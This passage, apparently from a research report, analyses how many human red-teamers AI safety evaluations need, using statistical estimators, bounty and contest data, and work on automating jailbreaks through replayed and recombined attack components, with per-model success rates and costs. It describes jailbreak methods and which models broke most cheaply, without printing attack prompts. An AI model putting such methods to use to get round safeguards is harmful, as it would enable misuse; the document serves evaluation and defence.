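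But if the organiser in this example allowed 40 times as many hours, the same 200 people would succeed. Stronger safeguards make a test more dependent on the elite if the time is fixed, or if the other testers would never have the necessary idea. The available evidence doesn't show whether those testers need more time or would never succeed.

The Constitutional Classifiers bounty seems to support the view that some people would never succeed. Participants found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. If one had been equally likely to appear in any hour of work, that result would put the rate below one per 1,575 hours, at 95% confidence. The institute's team broke a different well-protected model in about seven hours, a rate more than 200 times as high. But differences between the two targets could explain much of that gap, especially since the bounty's prototype refused so much ordinary traffic.

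Evaluators have little need for elite attackers when safeguards are weak. A competent tester with a public attack can break such safeguards in minutes, as the institute did with one model in ten minutes. The same is true of less protected subjects on an otherwise strong model. Attackers can also remove safeguards directly from open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. According to the summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Evaluators therefore probably depend most on top attackers in the few areas where companies have invested most, such as biological misuse.

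Better filters can also change which skills matter. Sharma and colleagues observe that attackers tend to target a system's weakest component, which in their bounty appeared to be the grading. The programming error was also outside the classifier. An organiser who responds to a stronger classifier by hiring only the best prompt writers might miss the person most likely to find the next serious flaw.

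### When one expert shares a find

Novices can use jailbreaks that experts post or sell, so an evaluator has to find whatever the best willing attacker could find, even if the typical criminal could never find it alone.

Random recruitment is unlikely to include the most able attacker. If an organiser randomly picks 183 testers from the same pool as 10,000 outside attackers, there is only a 1.8% chance that the most able person across both groups is a tester. Selecting people for experience improves the odds, and a test doesn't always need the best person, because several others may find the same flaw.

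A shared attack that is easy to adapt helps a novice more than one that works only after skilled revision and many failures. The largest attack family in the Arena needed only minor changes to work across 21 scenarios, so a novice could probably use it. Attacks that worked on Opus also transferred to other models at high rates. This suggests that an attack on the strongest model could put users of several other models at risk, at least where companies run those models without external filters, as the Arena did.

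Anthropic proposes to include these considerations in a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little human effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
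- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak scores low on discoverability if it requires specialist knowledge and high if it is already widely available online. The same jailbreak can therefore become more severe when someone posts it. A company that gives low priority to an expert's private find is partly betting that it will stay private or that the company can fix it first.

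Publication also gives the developer a chance to respond. Anthropic had an improved classifier ready within three weeks of the Amazon report. A jailbreak sold privately to a few buyers could keep working longer than one posted publicly, though fewer people would have it. Attackers can also share their methods as software. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

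### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim was to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with development. The company also announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, which Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links to stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking.

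In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the reason for the release pause was the need for better misuse filters. He also argued that AI development should slow down enough to be safe, but not stop. Red-teaming results may have influenced Anthropic's view of its filters, but the company has not publicly attributed the pause to a particular jailbreak. The August changes to Fable 5 show that Anthropic also wanted better filters because the existing ones were blocking too much legitimate work.

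## How many attackers an evaluation needs

If only a few people can find a flaw, an organiser who recruits at random may need hundreds of testers to include one of them. Suppose a fraction q of potential attackers can find the flaw. A randomly chosen attacker misses it with probability 1 − q, so n independent attackers all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance that somebody finds it, this probability must be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q), or roughly 3 ÷ q when q is small.

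If one attacker in 100 can find the flaw, the organiser needs 299 people. If one in 1,000 can, the number rises to 2,995. But if selective recruiting raises the share who can find it to 20%, 14 people are enough.

The organiser still has to find those 14 testers. Suppose 1% of applicants can find the flaw, and a short trial task lets through 90% of them and 3.6% of everyone else. About 20% of those who pass can find the flaw, but it takes about 310 applicants to get 14 passes, slightly more than the 299 testers needed without a trial. The trial does save hours, because most applicants do only the short task.

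These numbers are for a single flaw. If there are ten flaws, and a separate random 1% of attackers can find each one, 299 people have only a 60% chance of finding all ten. Raising that to 95% takes 525 people.

Organisers also rarely know q, the chance that any one recruit finds the flaw. If they think 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, the probability that 299 recruits all miss the flaw is about 40%, the average of 5% (if q is 1%) and 74% (if q is 0.1%). Putting the average q of 0.55% into the formula instead gives only 19%, which understates the risk of missing the flaw.

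### Independence, time and the choice of pool

The formula treats recruits as independent, but people who learned from the same forum may all know the same tricks. In an extreme case, 300 recruits might consist of 30 groups of ten, with everyone in a group knowing the same things. The chance that they all miss a flaw that 1% of attackers can find is then 74% instead of 5%.

It also assumes that everyone who could find the flaw has enough time to do so. If half of them run out of time, q falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the organiser needs 598 people.

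The hardest assumption to check is that the recruits resemble the attackers the developer is worried about. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared the flaws that outside hunters reported in the Chromium and Firefox browsers with those that criminals or other hostile groups had exploited. In Firefox, about 89% of the exploited flaws affected versions already released to the public, compared with about 58% of the reported flaws. In Chromium, the figures were 100% and 79%. The paper identified only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the comparison is tentative, but bug hunters and real attackers evidently don't search in quite the same places. Recruiting more people from the same pool won't help find a flaw if nobody in that pool would look where it is.

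With these assumptions, the formula also gives an upper limit on q when no attacker succeeds. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If 1.6% of such people could have found one in the time available, there was a 5% chance that none of the 183 would. So the result is compatible with a q of up to about 1.6%, or 160 people in a population of 10,000 similar attackers.

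### The effective number of attackers

A headcount overstates the size of a test if most recruits do very little. The effective number of attackers corrects for this by squaring each person's share of the attempts, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. The sum is the chance that two attempts picked at random came from the same person. If ten people each make a tenth of the attempts, the sum is 0.1 and the effective number is ten. If one person makes 91% of them and nine others make 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

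In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where 50 of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts, the effective number was at most about 64. That maximum applies if the 50 shared their 88% equally and the other 414 shared the remaining 12% equally:

50 × (0.88 ÷ 50)² + 414 × (0.12 ÷ 414)² ≈ 0.0155, and 1 ÷ 0.0155 ≈ 64.

Any inequality within the two groups lowers the number. For instance, if one person had made 20% of all attempts, the number could not have exceeded 20.

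Whether to use 464 or 64 depends on the flaw. Occasional participants count fully if an able person would spot the flaw within a few tries, but hardly at all if finding it takes weeks of work.

| Share of attackers who can find the flaw | Attackers needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 464 find it | Chance that 64 find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
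| 1% | 299 | 99% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% | 6% |

The difference matters most for flaws that about 1% of attackers can find. An organiser who relies on the headcount would be almost certain that the contest had found such a flaw, when the real chance might be about 50%.

People who work equally hard may still duplicate each other's ideas. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the same formula, which statisticians call Kish's effective sample size, to a collection of jailbreaks and discounts near-duplicates. It describes each jailbreak as a set of building blocks. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every jailbreak uses. The paper then replaces the formula's sum of squares with a sum over all pairs of jailbreaks, in which each pair contributes the product of its two shares multiplied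 by its similarity.

An organiser could calculate an effective number of attackers in the same way. If 50 people do equal amounts of work and the similarity between any two of them is 0.2, the effective number is 4.6. With a thousand such people, it would still be less than 5.

But the discounted number measures average variety, so it can understate the contribution of the most important attacker. Replacing one of the 50 with someone who has nothing in common with the others raises it only from 4.6 to 4.8, even if she is the only one who can find the worst flaw.

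### Why attempts by one person are not independent

A participant's attempts tend to resemble one another because they rely on the same skills and favourite tricks, so the Arena's 271,588 attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same person, and suppose everyone makes m attempts. Each attempt is correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the overall success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all attempts were independent. *GYROval* (2026) credits this multiplier, the design effect, to Kish.

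For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 questions. The correlation between answers to the same question was 0.258. The design effect was therefore 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

The Arena's participants made very different numbers of attempts, so m has to be an average weighted by each person's number of attempts. That average, the total number of attempts divided by the effective number of attackers, is at least 4,200. The simple average of 585 attempts per person is much too low.

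Even a small correlation matters when m is this large. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is at least 43, and the 271,588 attempts are equivalent to at most about 6,300 independent ones. With an overall success rate of 3.2%, a ρ of 0.01 means that attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Nobody has published the true figure for the Arena, but differences that large would not be surprising.

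Making the contest longer would help little. When m is large, the number of independent attempts is roughly the effective number of attackers divided by ρ, regardless of the total number of attempts. In this example, the number of independent attempts could not exceed about 6,400 without new attackers or a more even division of the work.

Dziemian and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for the success rates of attacks against three kinds of agent, without explaining how they calculated them. If the attempts were independent, each interval would extend 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) on either side of the success rate p, where n is the number of attempts. Solving for n using the published widths gives about 90,000 attempts against tool-using agents, 38,000 against agents that operate a computer and 85,000 against coding agents.

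That makes 213,000 in total, a little below the number of attempts participants made, and the gap may come from a pilot round that the main results leave out. So the intervals seem to treat every attempt as independent, with little or no allowance for people who made thousands. The last column below shows roughly how wide the intervals would be if ρ were 0.01 and the effective number of attackers were 64 for each kind of agent.

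| Kind of agent | Success rate | Published interval | Interval with ρ at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% | 2.7–3.6% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% | 2.1–2.9% |

Tool-using agents would still stand out, but the other two intervals would overlap. Overlap alone wouldn't prove the two rates are the same, especially if many people attacked both kinds of agent. *Who Gets Named* makes a similar point about comparing AI models. Every model there answered every question, so differences between questions largely cancelled out, and applying the design effect would have been a mistake. The Arena is an intermediate case, because each participant tried only about four of the 13 models on average.

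An analyst with the full data does not need to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which extend the usual formula by adding the product of the deviations for every pair of results in the same cluster. A cluster of identical results then counts as a single observation, and if the results within clusters are unrelated, the formula gives the usual standard error.

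According to *GYROval*, this method usually needs at least about 50 clusters, and with only 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes cases where standard confidence intervals fail on clustered data. The Arena has 464 clusters, but its effective number of attackers is at most 64, so it may be closer to that minimum than its cluster count suggests.

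An organiser could also resample people. Sharma and colleagues did this when they estimated how many hours testers had spent on Anthropic's bounty. They drew 100,000 random samples from the participants who had answered their survey and checked how much the estimate varied. An organiser could do the same with success rates, keeping all of a person's attempts together in each sample.

### How good the best attacker is

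A larger group will usually have a better top attacker, but how much better depends on how widely skill varies. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of ten people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Adding 90 people to a group of ten therefore raises the top attacker's skill by about one standard deviation on average, and adding another 900 raises it by only 0.7 more.

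Recruiting from a more skilled pool greatly reduces the number of attackers needed. If finding a flaw takes skill three standard deviations above the general average, only about 0.13% of people have it, and an evaluation needs about 2,200 random recruits to have a 95% chance of including one of them. In a pool whose average is one standard deviation higher, 2.3% have the skill, and about 130 recruits are enough.

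Adding attackers raises the best result far more if finds per attacker follow a power law. With a tail exponent of γ, one attacker in n exceeds n^(1/γ) finds, which is a reasonable estimate for the best of n. Maillart and colleagues found a γ of 1.63 on HackerOne. At that exponent, the estimate grows about fourfold with each tenfold increase in n, so the best of ten hunters would have about four finds, the best of 100 about 17, and the best of 1,000 about 69.

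The best of 1,000 hunters probably wouldn't reach 69, though, because of the apparent cut-off at about 40 finds in one programme. The power law predicts a top score of 40 with about 410 hunters, so recruiting more should hardly raise it. These scores also count finds rather than measure skill.

A small pilot test can't easily show which curve applies, because the two differ mostly in the extreme tail, where a pilot has few people or none. Statisticians can extrapolate from observed extremes. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does this to predict the largest difference in a program's resource use that a longer automated test would find. This would probably be harder for a red-teaming contest, because a program can produce millions of comparable runs, while a contest has only a few hundred people, who work on different targets for different numbers of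 hours.

Research on automated testing also suggests that adding more attackers of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers, which test software with malformed input. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new bugs to be found in a fixed time, perhaps doubling for each additional bug. People differ more than copies of a program do, so the returns from recruiting need not fall as fast, but an organiser should expect a similar pattern if all the recruits think alike.

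### Estimating what nobody has found

All these calculations start from a guess about how many people can find a flaw. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest, and the rare species in their sample help them do it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' methods to fuzzing by treating each test input as a captured animal and each path through the program as a species.

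The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimator, which gives the chance that the next observation will be a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of observations, n. This works because f₁ ÷ n is the chance that an observation picked at random is the only one of its species, and so would have been new had it come last.

Chao1 estimates the number of unseen species, f₀, as about f₁² ÷ 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If species i turns up at random, λᵢ times on average, the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the sums over all species of e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the other two, so, in expected values, f₀ is at least f₁² ÷ 2f₂. The two sides are equal only if every species is equally common,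 and otherwise Chao1 gives a minimum.

In a hypothetical red-teaming exercise, participants file 200 reports, each recording one flaw found by one person. The reports cover 70 different flaws, of which 30 appear once and ten appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate is that 15% of further reports will reveal a new flaw. Chao1 suggests that at least 45 flaws remain unseen, so the test has found at most about 61% of all the flaws. A test can therefore miss about two-fifths of the flaws even when an estimated 85% of further reports would be repeats.

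Böhme demonstrated both estimators by running a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 99.7% |

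The chance that the next input would take a new path fell from about seven in a million at 12 hours to less than one in a million at 24 hours. Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at that point. But the 24-hour estimate implied a total of only about 5,200 paths, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. It had therefore found at most about 94% of the paths by 24 hours. The estimate's error was small, but dangerous because it made the testing look more complete than it was.

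Forecasts of progress had a similar weakness. Böhme predicted how much of the program's code the fuzzer would cover if it ran longer, and eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. One forecast put coverage after 15 minutes at 71.7%, up from 70.5% at ten minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. In red-teaming, a similar jump could happen when somebody thinks of a new kind of attack, and nobody could predict it from the earlier counts.

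The estimates also cover only what the fuzzer can reach with its starting files and its ways of changing them. In red-teaming, the equivalent limit is what the attackers in the pool might think of. A flaw that none of them could find never affects the counts, so no estimate based on those counts can include it.

A test that finds no breaks has no flaws to count. Fuzzing avoids this problem by counting program paths instead of errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is then an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers an error. The limit holds because an input that triggers an error would also count as something new. Language models have no obvious equivalent. An analyst could sort a model's responses into types, but the limit would hold only if every successful attack were sure to produce a new type.

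### When attackers learn or bring a cluster of finds

Good–Turing assumes that the chance of finding each flaw stays the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they build on inputs that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular flaw rises as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting error adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that research on such fuzzers has shown that older methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. People also learn from their failures, probably in less predictable ways, so estimates from a red-teaming contest are likely to have the same problem.

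Finds that arrive together cause an error in the opposite direction. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely visited branch. On its hundredth run, a fuzzer enters that branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing divides that by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. Three runs do, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

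The same correction helps when one attacker makes most of the unusual finds. Suppose 100 people take part and only one of them finds flaws that nobody else does, 40 in total. Dividing 40 by 100 gives an estimated average of 0.4 new flaws per extra recruit. Counting the people with at least one unique find puts the estimated share of recruits who will add anything at only 1%. Both estimates can be right, because most recruits may add nothing while one in 100 adds dozens. An organiser who sees only the average might expect ten more recruits to find four new flaws, but they will most likely find none.

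Nobody knows the true number of reachable paths in a large program, so it is hard to tell which estimator to trust. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs where that number is known. For real programs, they propose grouping the same data into blocks of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour, and checking whether the estimate changes. A red-teaming organiser could group reports by person, team or day. If the estimates differ widely, none of them is reliable.

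Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that existing estimators tend to be too low. They plan to test a proposed stopping rule, under which the estimate is trusted only after the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The mathematical argument for the rule covers only cases where all items are equally easy to find. The red-teaming example above, with 30 flaws seen once and 10 seen twice, would not have met the rule's condition.

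### Comparing two teams

Capture–recapture needs only two separate teams to estimate the total number of flaws. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* flaws are found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. The method treats the second team's finds as a sample of all flaws, so the share of them that the first team also found should match the share of all flaws that the first team found.

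Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings gives far too low a number when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 easy flaws, which each team independently finds with probability 0.6, and 50 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.05. On average, each team finds 30 easy flaws and 2.5 hard ones, or 32.5 in total. The teams have an average of 18.125 flaws in common, almost all of them easy. The estimated total is 32.5² ÷ 18.125, or about 58 flaws, but the model has 100.

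Together, the teams find about 47 flaws, including 84% of the easy ones but fewer than 10% of the hard ones. Their findings overlap almost entirely on easy flaws. The teams would take this overlap as a sign that few flaws remain and estimate their coverage at 80%, when it is really 47%.

If both teams find the same flaws hard to detect, the expected estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their average. Stronger safeguards may worsen this underestimate if they leave some flaws that any competent tester can find and others that only an expert could.

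Analysing the hard flaws separately would remove the bias in theory, but there is an 88% chance that the two teams find no hard flaw in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. The organiser would also have to know which flaws are hard, and experts could judge the difficulty only of the flaws that were found.

Teams with different specialities produce the opposite error. If the flaws that are hard for the first team are easy for the second, and vice versa, the teams find only about three of the same flaws, and the estimate rises to about 350. Real teams may share some blind spots and differ in others, so an organiser can't treat the estimate as a minimum.

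### Rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox

The best data on how often people find the same flaw come from the Chromium and Firefox bug trackers, which keep duplicate reports. In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) followed the links from each Chromium duplicate back to the original report. Atefi and colleagues later extended this work to Firefox and removed repeat reports by the same person. Their data cover 25,358 valid reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox.

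| | Chromium, released versions | Chromium, development versions | Firefox, released versions | Firefox, development versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

About nine in ten flaws therefore had only one known finder. An earlier estimate of the rediscovery rate for Microsoft products was similar, at 7.7%, but it was based on just 14 rediscovered flaws.

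Some of the others may have had only one finder because they were fixed before anyone else found them. While a Chromium flaw remained unfixed, the chance that someone rediscovered it on day t was roughly 0.01 × t^(−0.70). Adding this up over 100 days gives about 10%, and the corresponding curve for Firefox gives about 13%. These totals are rough because the published coefficients have only one significant figure. They suggest that most flaws would have gone months without a second finder even if nobody had fixed them.

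The decline over time is a sign that flaws vary in difficulty. Atefi and colleagues infer that hunters find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Capture–recapture estimates come out too low when flaws vary in this way. However, some early duplicates may have another cause, such as several hunters examining the same new feature.

In both browsers, hunters rediscovered critical flaws more often than moderate ones, which Atefi and colleagues attribute partly to higher rewards. If AI safeguards are similar, paying more for the worst jailbreaks could lead more attackers to find the same ones, and an organiser needs that overlap to estimate how many remain unfound. Internal teams and outside hunters reported significantly different kinds of flaws, so an estimate of the total based on the overlap between the two groups could be too high.

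An AI contest could provide cleaner data than a browser's bug tracker, because organisers usually leave flaws unfixed until the end, which lets several people find the same one. To collect these data, the organiser would have to pay for independent rediscoveries, or at least record them.

### Why breaks kept rising in the Arena

The number of successful attacks in the Arena rose roughly in line with the number of attempts on every model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. A less cautious reading is that participants might have kept finding new flaws and a longer contest might have found many more.

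Breaks can continue at a steady rate after participants stop finding new flaws. Suppose a model has ten flaws, and participants find all of them in the first 4,000 attempts. If they then exploit the same flaws with slightly reworded attacks, and 5% succeed, every further 1,000 attempts bring 50 more breaks and no new flaws.

Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,670 times in 37 scenarios, so at least 98% of those breaks were in a scenario that somebody had already broken. Some may have exploited a new weakness in the same scenario, but the break curve can't show how many. The organisers also spread the scenarios over two waves, and the new targets in the second wave could have hidden a slowdown in breaks on the older ones.

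An accumulation curve would be more informative. The analyst groups the breaks by underlying flaw, adds participants one at a time in random order, and counts the distinct flaws found after each addition. Averaging over many random orders smooths the curve. The curve's last increase equals the number of flaws that only one participant found, divided by the number of participants. This is a rough estimate of how many new flaws one more similar participant would find.

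The analyst can then redraw the curve without the ten most productive people. If the second curve levels off well below the first, adding more people like those who remain would probably not have made up for losing those ten. If it is still climbing steeply, a larger group might have found much of what the ten found.

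## How expert attacks are turned into automated ones

An organiser who can't recruit enough strong attackers may try to reproduce their skill in software. The four main ways to do this each copy a different part of what an expert does.

| Route | What it copies from the expert | What happens when an attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The finished text | The program tries the next stored attack |
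| Recombination | The components, and sometimes the choice of which to combine | The program tries another combination |
| Search | The habit of revising an attack after seeing the response | The program writes a new version based on the results so far |
| Training | Whatever habits earned a reward in practice | The program revises the attack, and further training can also change how it attacks in future |

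### Replaying stored attacks

Gray Swan turned its spring 2025 contest into a benchmark of stored attacks. The researchers checked the successful attacks with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. This produced 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 behaviours. The limit of five keeps easily broken models from dominating the benchmark, but it doesn't stop prolific participants from doing so, since one person could have written all five attacks for a combination.

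When the attacks were new, the 19 models tested broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour. With ten queries, most models did so on nearly all behaviours. Many of these models had been targets in the contest, which gave the attacks an advantage, but the attacks also worked on two models that had not been targets.

Stored attacks become outdated because they can't change when the target does. Developers block well-known wordings or train new models to resist them, so the success rate falls even if a slightly different attack would still work. Gray Swan therefore keeps the benchmark private and plans to refresh it from later contests. It also withholds the test items behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, to keep them out of training data.

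A defence that stops most old attacks can still fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that use extra instructions or markers to keep a model on the user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report a smaller gap on a much stronger model. They reran human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all of them failed, though a grading error initially made one look successful. GPT-Red, an attacker OpenAI trained, wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and had a success rate just below 4%. An evaluator with only the stored human attacks would have measured a success rate of zero.

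Some old attacks keep working because nobody has fixed the weaknesses they exploit. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replaying old attacks is an easy way to find such weaknesses, but testers learn less from it about well-defended models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, scoring too high for the results to be informative. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December that includes common attack techniques, and it plans to add more sophisticated ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

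### Recombining the parts of known attacks

A program can get more out of known attacks by splitting them into parts that can be recombined. For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI assembled 67 such components. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone. The others are 21 additions, such as a persona for the model to adopt, 17 ways of transforming the content, such as encoding it, and six follow-up messages. Most components came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI usually rewrote them because companies tend to block exact copies. They can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

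The team generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. They tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. For four models, the first stage alone required 240,000 prompts.

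| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working across every domain. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

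The automated judge may partly explain the biology result. It missed 24% of the jailbreaks that human labellers counted as successful, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biological attack, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have fallen below the threshold only because of the judge.

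### What the dollar figures measure

The headline average is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. If many of those jailbreaks are variations on one idea, the average can make a model look cheaper to break than it is. The technical report therefore also estimates what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a given domain.

In this second method, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least half. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, including the first eight. With 103 requests, there is an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The estimated cost is

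c × (8 + 95s) × (V ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick test, and V is the number of candidates. W is the sum of the candidates' chances of passing both tests, so an attacker can expect to try V ÷ W candidates before one passes both. R corrects for near-duplicates; it starts at 1 and rises as the successful candidates share more components.

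For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the quick test, V is 1,000, W is 50 and R is 2. The attacker needs an average of 17.5 queries per candidate and tries 40 candidates, so the cost is $35.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 (chemistry) and $206 (cyber), excluding biology. The launch post puts the cyber cost at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The choice of method can therefore change which domain looks weakest, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants. FAR.AI found that the ranking of the models did not change. The quick test also saves money. Without it, the cyber cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro would rise from $581 to about $6,200.

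The figure for the strongest models is $14,200. It applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Unlike the other figures, it depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so it can't show which of these safeguards is stronger. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the share that would work is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

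### What the red-teamer's choices added

FAR.AI reports that expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The expert's list was only half as long as the random one, so the gain per combination was larger. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The published costs are for random search, so they don't include the red-teamer's time.

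FAR.AI concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed and did not uncover new ones, because the two lists tended to do well and badly on the same combinations of model and domain (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations). But the design made any other result unlikely. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 components, spread them evenly over the 23 core strategies and write one list for all the models. The experiment therefore measured how well an expert chooses among known techniques, and it can't show whether the same person, free to experiment, would have found a way past Claude Fable 5.

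Much of this judgement looks easy to copy. For each component, FAR.AI calculated how much including it in a random combination changed the success rate. The five components that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the rate, while five that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it. A program could learn these preferences from the random results and choose components accordingly, though it would learn much less from a model on which almost every combination fails.

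FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. The omitted attacks include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method introduced in February 2026. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

The July results also predate several leading models. Gray Swan has tested some of them with its own jailbreaks. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance of getting it to help with biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%. These per-attempt rates don't show what a universal jailbreak for either model would cost.

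### Searching with a language model

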